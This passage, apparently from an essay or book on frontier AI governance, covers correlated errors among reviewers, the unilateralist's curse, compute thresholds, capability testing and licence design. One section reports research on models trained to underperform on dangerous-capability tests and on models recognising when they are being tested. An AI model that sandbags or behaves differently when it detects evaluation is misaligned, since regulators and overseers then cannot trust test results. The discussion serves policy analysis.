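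People may be more independent than AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI judges 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The panel was worth about two independent votes, while human annotators scored between four and six on the same measure across three sets of questions. However, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct. This probably makes the people look more independent than they are.

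*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that models may appear to agree much more than independent models would, but that this excess can virtually disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated judges would often fail on them together. The choice of baseline matters for explaining shared errors, but it matters less to a regulator, because a dangerous model still gets released if every reviewer misses a danger that is hard to see.

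### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin introduced wild rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one person to do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show how a group of well-meaning people can do harm when any one of them can act alone, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

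Even if no developer is reckless or selfish, the chance that at least one wrongly releases something dangerous grows with the number of developers. If each of *N* developers independently has a chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 2 per cent chance each, this is about 18 per cent for ten developers and about 64 per cent for fifty.

Developers could reduce the problem by sharing evidence, or by setting a higher bar for release because others face the same choice. They could also leave the decision to a law, a vote or one person. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. This is a useful argument for a single authority, which would reduce the number of people who can make the fatal mistake even if it were no wiser than the developers.

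A regulator would usually add a second check to developers' own judgement. If it independently stopped four in five of the dangerous models that developers wanted to release, the 18 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent. If it relied on the developers' own tests, the figure might hardly fall.

Giving everyone a veto can be as bad as letting everyone release, because the same arithmetic applies. If ten regulators must all approve a model, and each wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, about 65 per cent of safe models will be blocked by at least one regulator, assuming their errors are independent.

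Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly:

- Developers don't act purely for the common good. They earn money from releases and race one another, so their individual chances of a bad release are probably higher than honest error alone would make them.
- Their errors are probably not independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a bad release could be as low as 2 per cent, but all ten might then release a dangerous model together.
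- Some releases are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights.
- Developers live under different governments. Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national laws can simply move the problem up a level, because the most optimistic country is then the likeliest to allow the release.

One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. They concede that history does not clearly support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession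 against them.

The objection seems right about speech. An authority that can block a release should not also be able to stop an employee from reporting a danger or a researcher from publishing an unwelcome test result. The objection is much weaker for releases that nobody can reverse, because a single failure could be catastrophic even if the average record is good.

### Weakest links and best shots

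In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer also distinguished shared benefits that depend on the total of everyone's efforts from those that depend only on the worst effort or the best. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke, so protection is a weakest-link good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates a best-shot good with a city with several walls, where only the highest matters.

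On Anarchia, a neighbour's high dyke can't make up for a low one, so people gain little by leaving the work to others. With a best-shot good, one person's success helps everyone, so people are tempted to wait for somebody else to pay for it. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that such free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

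Preventing a dangerous release is close to a weakest-link good. If nine developers cut their chance of a bad release to 0.1 per cent but the tenth stays at 15 per cent, the combined chance is still nearly 16 per cent. Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people with different costs join, because the system is only as reliable as its least willing contributor. Even people who would all prefer a high standard can get stuck at a low one, since nobody gains by doing better alone. A legal standard of care helps by giving them all the same level to aim for.

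The experiments on free riding are less reassuring about AI than they seem, because a careless developer may escape most of the harm it causes, whereas an islander who builds a low dyke gets flooded too. The least careful developer matters only if its model is capable enough to be dangerous, so a common rule can leave most small developers alone as long as the regulator can tell which models are dangerous.

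Brooks also objects that a worried islander can build a wall around their own land. If two people split a square island equally, they can protect it together by walling its four sides. If they act separately, one can wall off their own half, which takes three side-lengths of wall including the border, and the other can wall the remaining coast, which takes two. They build five lengths instead of four, but the first person no longer depends on the second. Resilience can work this way against many cyberattacks, but a hospital can't easily wall itself off from an epidemic.

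Looking for unknown flaws is a best-shot task, since one good discovery can be enough. If each of ten teams has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent, and with twenty teams it rises to 88 per cent. The formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps that one party can succeed alone. If all the teams use the same method, the chance stays near 10 per cent however many there are.

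### Sorting the tasks

For each safety task, a designer can ask how far one party's mistake would spread, whether anyone could undo it, whether extra parties would make different mistakes, and how much harm a wrong refusal would do. The answers suggest different arrangements for five common tasks.

| Task | What mostly sets the result | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a catastrophic release | The least careful developer with a capable model | One authority, using several different reviewers |
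| Finding new failure modes | The best search | Many independent teams |
| Setting test methods | The lowest standard allowed, and the flaws that tests share | One body for the minimum, evaluators for the rest |
| Responding to incidents | The first to notice and the last to repair | Many to raise the alarm, one to coordinate |
| Regulating ordinary uses | The total of many separate decisions | Courts and regulators close to each use |

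The case for a single authority is strongest for blocking catastrophic releases, because many developers could make the mistake, everyone would suffer from it, and it might be impossible to reverse. The authority could have three groups review each model using different methods, and require two or three approvals depending on how bad the possible harm is. Using several groups would also give some protection against poor leadership. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time in centralized systems, so separate bodies should appoint the reviewers. The authority's veto should cover only severe dangers, because for milder ones the harm from blocking safe models soon outweighs the benefit.

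Finding new failure modes calls for many independent testers rather than a single authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to test models, many more than the companies employ or hire for this work. They need access to the models and assurance that developers won't sue them. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour for such testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised embedded evaluators privileges similar to those of employees, but warns that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. A central authority could help by guaranteeing access and letting the testers choose what to look for.

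Some safety research costs too much for small teams. Companies may also underfund safety because it is a public good (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with its own computing power and access to leading models. Pooling money makes sense for work that needs a very large budget, but the project should supplement independent teams rather than replace them.

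Choosing test methods is the hardest task to assign to either one authority or several. Without a common minimum, a developer can choose the evaluator with the easiest tests, even when private auditors compete under a public licence. But evaluators that rely only on a common test are more likely to make the same errors. One body could set the minimum and require each evaluator to add tests of its own. It could then check how independent the evaluators are by giving them all some cases with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same ones, much as Hossain and colleagues recommend for AI judges.

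Incident reports should come from many places, because anyone might be the first to notice a problem. The repair then needs one named coordinator, since every unrepaired system remains a risk and overlapping agencies can leave gaps, as they did in South Africa. Several bodies could have the power to order a short pause, because a two-day false alarm does relatively little harm. Extending the pause should require the coordinator's approval. Otherwise, the most nervous body could prolong it indefinitely.

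Ordinary uses of AI rarely need a single authority. A bad hiring tool harms the people it rejects, but a court or labour regulator can order the employer to stop using it, and other employers can learn from the case. Much of the relevant knowledge is local, and the total harm is mostly the sum of harms from separate uses rather than the result of the worst one. Wrong refusals would also block many useful applications. A central office can still collect complaints from the various regulators, since a flaw that looks minor in one hospital may be serious if a thousand hospitals use the same model.

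## Choosing what the regulator measures

An authority that can block catastrophic releases can't test every model, so it needs a measure for choosing the few worth examining. AI oversight comes closest to Scott's legibility at this step, because the authority may never examine a model that scores low on the chosen measure. As the smallpox campaign and the German timber tables showed, a flawed first measure does much less harm if someone can replace it.

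### Why regulators count compute

Regulators usually measure training compute, and Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. A regulator can also count compute, estimate it before training begins, and check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data.

One way to estimate training compute is from the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers know the parameter and token counts in advance because they have to plan how many chips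 to use and for how long.

The other method estimates computation from the hardware. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. An inspector can multiply that by the number of chips and weeks, then allow for idle time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the results of the two methods as a check. A developer hiding a large run would have to falsify both, and the company renting out the chips would have its own records.

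Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times that for 10²⁶. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute to notify the government, explain how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

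The EU's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

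California and New York returned to 10²⁶ FLOP and added the $500 million revenue test for their main duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and found only two above the American threshold of 10²⁶.

Europeans and Americans are now arguing about the lower figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update its threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. In October the investor David Sacks attacked a draft American bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for using 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point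 that many companies could cross the threshold at $7 million or less per run, but that does not show whether their models would be harmless.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

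If the compute needed for a capability halves every *h* months, a capability that once took *C* FLOP takes *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. With *h* = 8, three years bring 4.5 halvings, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 22.6, from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4.4 × 10²³. EU negotiators agreed on their 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in late 2023, so on this estimate a model as capable as one that only just crossed it then could now stay far below it.

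The true rate may be much faster. Ho's new best guess, counting every stage of training, is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year. Ho published the estimate in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1,000 in three years, from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the hardware would cost about $7,000 instead of $7 million.

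Other researchers get different rates because they measure capability differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete and gets about 3.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine scores from 38 tests into one scale and get sixfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

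| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁵ FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²² |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

These rates are all uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 2024 halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Across that interval, the three-year figure ranges from 3.9 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho's 80 per cent range for the newer guess is wider, from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

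These calculations also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, small developers benefit less from these innovations than large ones do, and the required compute has fallen less than the table suggests. However, the experiments were tiny by today's standards, so they aren't conclusive.

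Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. More models therefore cross a fixed compute threshold every year, while some models can now have the abilities it was meant to catch without crossing it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that about 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306.

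One solution is to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. In the same forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability gets harder to track as efficiency improves.

This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a model does not become safer because somebody trains a bigger one. Suppose the largest model of 2026 could help someone make a pathogen. If the frontier grew fivefold a year, an identical model trained in 2028 would use at most a twenty-fifth of the compute of the largest run and would fall outside the rule. A moving threshold suits undiscovered dangers, which will probably appear first in the biggest models. For a known danger, the threshold has to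 fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering it works only for a while, because dangerous training runs could eventually become too small for anyone to monitor.

### What training compute leaves out

After the main training run, known as pre-training, a developer can improve a model through post-training, which covers everything done to the model before release, such as training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for solving problems. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although in 2024 fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually used only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. They recommend counting only pre-training compute, because developers fine-tune models so often that measuring each time would be impractical.

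That advice has aged badly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of about a year of frontier progress. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the more capable model.

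Models can also use extra computation each time they answer. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps first, and a user can have any model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The training figure does not include this computation, which may let a model complete a dangerous task it would otherwise fail. The same training figure can therefore correspond to several levels of risk.

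Distillation is a third gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with far less compute. In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the original training compute. The EU's rules are meant to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

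Compute is still informative about models at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released up to March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but for only 32 per cent of the variation across all the models. Even among models from the same developer and period, the less efficient ones needed about 40 times as much compute to reach the same performance as the more efficient ones. The data end before GPT-5, so the frontier figure may now be too high.

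### Whether a crude first filter is good enough

In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete and that compute is a poor guide to risk, because small models often outperform larger ones.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it predicts a model's training error, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risk, and each link is imperfect. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They think regulators should use it only as a first filter to select models for a closer look, then use evaluations to decide which safeguards to require. A developer could stop taking precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

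This answer works for models that cross the line unnecessarily, because the second stage can let them go, but it is weaker for dangerous models that stay below the line and never reach the second stage. The first threshold should therefore be low, which is reasonable only if crossing it creates little work for developers, such as notifying a regulator. The EU requires evaluations, risk assessments and incident reporting for models that cross its line, which makes a low threshold much harder to justify.

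The European Commission can individually designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it. This makes the EU's system less brittle than a numerical threshold alone would be, provided that officials hear about such models in time.

### Testing what a model can do

In a capability test, the model attempts a task similar to the feared harm, such as finding a flaw in real software or correcting a failed laboratory procedure. The results are much closer to what a regulator wants to know. But tests cost more than counting FLOP, and evaluators can run them only once a model exists, so Heim and Koessler rule them out as a first filter.

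A regulator also needs more than one overall score, because a model that ranks higher overall can be weaker at a particular task. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, but Fable was ahead on software engineering. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs different tests from one worried about biological weapons.

Test results are also better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that completes a dangerous task on questions it has not seen before almost certainly has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have been given too little time, the wrong tools or no fine-tuning. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a strong incentive to test half-heartedly, and could also train the model to fail. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that models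 can be made to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance.

Some models may hide an ability without anyone asking them to. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, although not as well as people could. If a model can recognize a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, although recognizing the test doesn't prove that it will behave differently.

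In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI regulators could similarly examine records of real use, with privacy protections, and make their tests resemble that use as closely as possible. They also have to keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but they can still publish their methods so that outside researchers can look for mistakes.

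### Measuring the company instead

The regulator could instead choose companies by revenue or research spending and apply the rules to everything they develop. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Rules about a company's security, internal use of AI and incident reporting can cover a model still in training. Because a company changes more slowly than its models, these rules also don't require a new decision about every update.

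Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of danger. As of 2025, Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Measuring research spending would catch a company like that, but it might also catch a carmaker with a large self-driving programme and miss a small team that distils a powerful model cheaply.

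A regulator could also measure how many users a model has. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission that calls this the model's "reach". Reach makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as misleading advice to millions of people, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user.

Every one of these measures gives developers something to manipulate:

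| Measure | When the regulator can know it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Build on another company's model, or rely on computation at use time |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Train on the questions, test weakly, or teach the model to fail |
| Revenue | After accounts close | Develop the model before selling anything, or in a separate company |
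| Research spending | Roughly in advance, from budgets | Move costs to a partner, or classify them as something else |
| Number of users | After release | Publish the weights, so that nobody can count the users |

Some of these tactics are also ordinary business decisions. OpenAI had commercial reasons to post-train a smaller model, regardless of the thresholds. A regulator can therefore lose track of the frontier without anyone trying to deceive it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends ways to close gaps in compute rules, but better legal drafting can't do much when the whole industry changes how it builds models.

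### When the measures disagree

A regulator will need several measures, and the law must specify how to combine them. Suppose a compute threshold and a revenue threshold each miss one dangerous model in five, independently of one another. The rules would miss 36 per cent of dangerous models if they applied only to developers that exceed both thresholds, but 4 per cent if exceeding either were enough.

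California and New York apply their main duties only to developers that exceed both size thresholds. That spares small firms much paperwork, but it makes dangerous models easier to miss. A better rule would let any one measure trigger light duties, such as notification and a short test, and reserve heavier duties for models that these checks show to be risky. Even then, 4 per cent would be optimistic. A small company distilling a powerful model could fall below both thresholds, so adding a capability test would help more than adding another measure of size.

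If a model used little compute but does well on a dangerous task, the regulator should repeat the test with new questions to rule out memorization. If the result holds, the regulator should accept it, bring the model under the rules, and find out how the developer built it. One such model may be an exception, but several in a year would mean that the compute threshold is too high.

The regulator should be more suspicious in the opposite case, when a very large model does badly on the tests. Before easing the rules on it, the regulator should have independent evaluators retest it with fine-tuning, better tools and more computation at use time, and look for signs that it recognized the test. If the model still does badly, its size alone is a poor reason to keep it under expensive rules.

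Real-world harm should count for more than any of these measures. If a regulator learns that a model it had classed as harmless was involved in a serious attack, it should change the classification first and then work out which measure failed.

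## Designing a licence for frontier models

Identifying which models to examine achieves little unless someone can stop a dangerous one. A licence gives a regulator that power. How well the regulator uses it depends on who must apply, at what stage and on what evidence. It also depends on who decides, how long they may take, and how anyone can challenge the result. In June 2026 the US government began deciding which frontier models could reach the public without having published answers to most of these questions.

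### The 2023 proposals

Licensing became a mainstream proposal in the spring of 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing or registration for the most capable models. Microsoft also supported licensing, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing* (2023).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), the white paper that Howard criticized, described how a licence might work. Its contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They presented licensing as the strictest of several options, suitable only for the riskiest activities, and warned that it could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. They also feared that a government acting too early would lock in immature rules, and that a regulator without enough expertise would fall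 under the influence of the companies it regulated.

Many of their readers were less cautious. Toner recalls that licensing was the go-to recommendation for months among people in AI policy who focused on existential risk. Participants in workshops she helped organize that summer concluded that it was infeasible, and in October 2023 Toner and Fist explained why. Nobody had mature practices for managing the risks of frontier models, and government agencies had too little expertise. Heavy requirements might also push developers to build models in ways the rules didn't cover. Toner and Fist preferred to start with a registry, to which developers would report their training compute, test results and safety practices. The office running it could gain expertise and take on more responsibilities later.

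Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, and several other developers agreed to do so in 2026, as the James Madison Institute notes. But in June 2026 companies were only starting to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A regulator could now run a licensing scheme, but it would still have to invent some of the standards as it went along.

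### Who applies, and at what stage

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper puts the number of American frontier firms at five to ten, few enough that a regulator could know each one well. The regulator could license the company, the individual model, or both. A company licence could cover security and incident reporting, but major new models also need their own approval, because a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

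Updates are harder to handle because developers revise their models constantly. Requiring approval for every revision would overwhelm the regulator with applications, but requiring it for none would let a developer turn an approved model into a very different one through a series of small changes. Fixing the list of covered models in a statute would make the rule brittle. The rule would be more adaptive if the regulator could revise a published test for who must apply, and give any developer a quick ruling on whether a model or an update meets it.

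*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, from AI as Normal Technology, objects that malicious developers won't apply for a licence. That is true, so licensing requires a way to detect unlicensed training. The objection is weaker for frontier models, which only a few well-known companies can currently afford to build.

Anderljung and colleagues warn that a check just before release could come too late, because thieves could steal a model before then and its developer might already be using it internally. Approval during development has precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Smith (2024) proposed licensing that covers the whole life of an AI system.

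A single check just before launch is brittle, because by then the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and announced a date, and officials face an all-or-nothing decision under pressure. Several smaller decisions would be better. The regulator could check security before training, then allow internal use, then release to cybersecurity defenders, and finally release to everyone. Each step would produce evidence for the next, and officials could reverse any of the early ones.

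### What counts as evidence

American drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally through controlled trials, that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Researchers have quantified both kinds of mistake the agency can make.

The painkiller Vioxx is a famous case of wrongful approval. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

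Wrongful delay is less visible, but it became easier to study after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their highest estimate of the harm from unsafe drugs, which rested on an extreme assumption, was about 56,000 years lost.

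Deadlines may also have led to rushed decisions. In the same year, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter's team was right, a regulator that sets itself a deadline should also hire enough people to meet it.

The standard of proof for licensing an AI model should depend on what is at stake, as it should for drugs. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5 per cent risk of approving a drug that does nothing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that it should accept a risk of 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, but less than 2 per cent for prostate cancer.

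Unlike a drug, which can be tested on patients who resemble its future users, a frontier model cannot be tested against a representative sample of future attackers. An AI regulator will therefore have to rely more than a drug regulator on argument and on monitoring after release.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) compares broad duties, such as keeping a model secure, with precise rules about which tests to run. Precise rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner, and developers may meet them without making anything safer. The paper recommends starting with broad duties under close supervision and making them more specific as knowledge improves. This seems right for AI, as long as the regulator publishes its reasoning in each case, because otherwise a broad duty lets officials demand whatever they like.

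Anderljung and colleagues add two useful rules. They would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. They would also keep approval open to revision. Developers might repeat a short risk assessment every three months, and a model with uncertain risks could face extra restrictions for, say, a year.

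### Who does the checking

Aviation provides some of the best evidence that regulators can make a dangerous technology safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better equipment explains part of this, but the industry also learns systematically from failure. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and can blame the FAA. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, so pilots can describe their mistakes without reporting directly to the FAA, which licenses them.

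The FAA nevertheless failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful that year but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and key FAA engineers did not know about it.

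Boeing surveyed the people doing the checks in 2016, and 39 per cent of those who responded reported undue pressure. A House committee later obtained the internal survey. The FAA also responded slowly to the first crash. It estimated that MAX aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

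The FAA could not realistically have ended delegation. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would also have to delegate, since the developers employ most of the people who know their models well. Delegation becomes brittle when the regulator can no longer judge the quality of the work. The regulator can guard against this by repeating a random sample of the developer's tests, requiring notice of every significant change, and giving the developer's engineers a private way to contact it. A separate body should investigate accidents, because a regulator that approved a model has reasons not to examine its own mistake too closely.

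### How long a decision takes

American nuclear licensing shows how slow a careful regulator can become. In March 2008 Southern Company's nuclear subsidiary applied for a licence to build and run two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted it almost four years later, approving new reactors for the first time since 1978. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application of about 12,000 pages and submitted it at the end of 2016. The NRC finished certifying the design in January 2023. By then NuScale was planning a version with over 50 per cent more power, which needed another approval and did not get it until May 2025.

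Licensing is only partly to blame for the high cost of American reactors. The Vogtle project cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, and much of the overrun came from construction problems after the NRC had approved it. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. But the NRC's fees add to the cost. It bills applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review, so they pay more when it is slow.

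Delay also harms people. Our World in Data estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. When utilities burned coal because they could not build a reactor in time, people died, but nobody could trace a particular death to a slow review.

A four-year review would be far too slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, other developers could match the model with a ten-thousandth of the compute by the end of the review, and the licence would have held back only the company that applied for it.

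A deadline is useful only if the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Officials can refuse a model by doing nothing if it stays blocked after the deadline, while automatic approval lets a developer submit more documents than they can review in time. The FDA's rule for starting human trials is a reasonable compromise. A company may begin 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, in which case the agency has up to another 30 days to explain why in writing. For AI, a missed deadline could automatically allow release to a limited group while a senior official or a court takes over the decision.

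### How to challenge a decision

A court hearing an appeal has little to examine unless the licensing decision comes with written reasons. American law already has a model for such review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The First Amendment may not protect AI models in the same way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. That seems sensible, because prompt decisions and court review would be useful even if the weights were not speech.

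Appeals by developers can correct only wrongful refusals of a licence. A company whose model is approved has no reason to appeal, and the people the model might harm usually know nothing about it. A good system would therefore let independent evaluators request a review of an approval and require the regulator to answer them in writing.

### The American system of 2026

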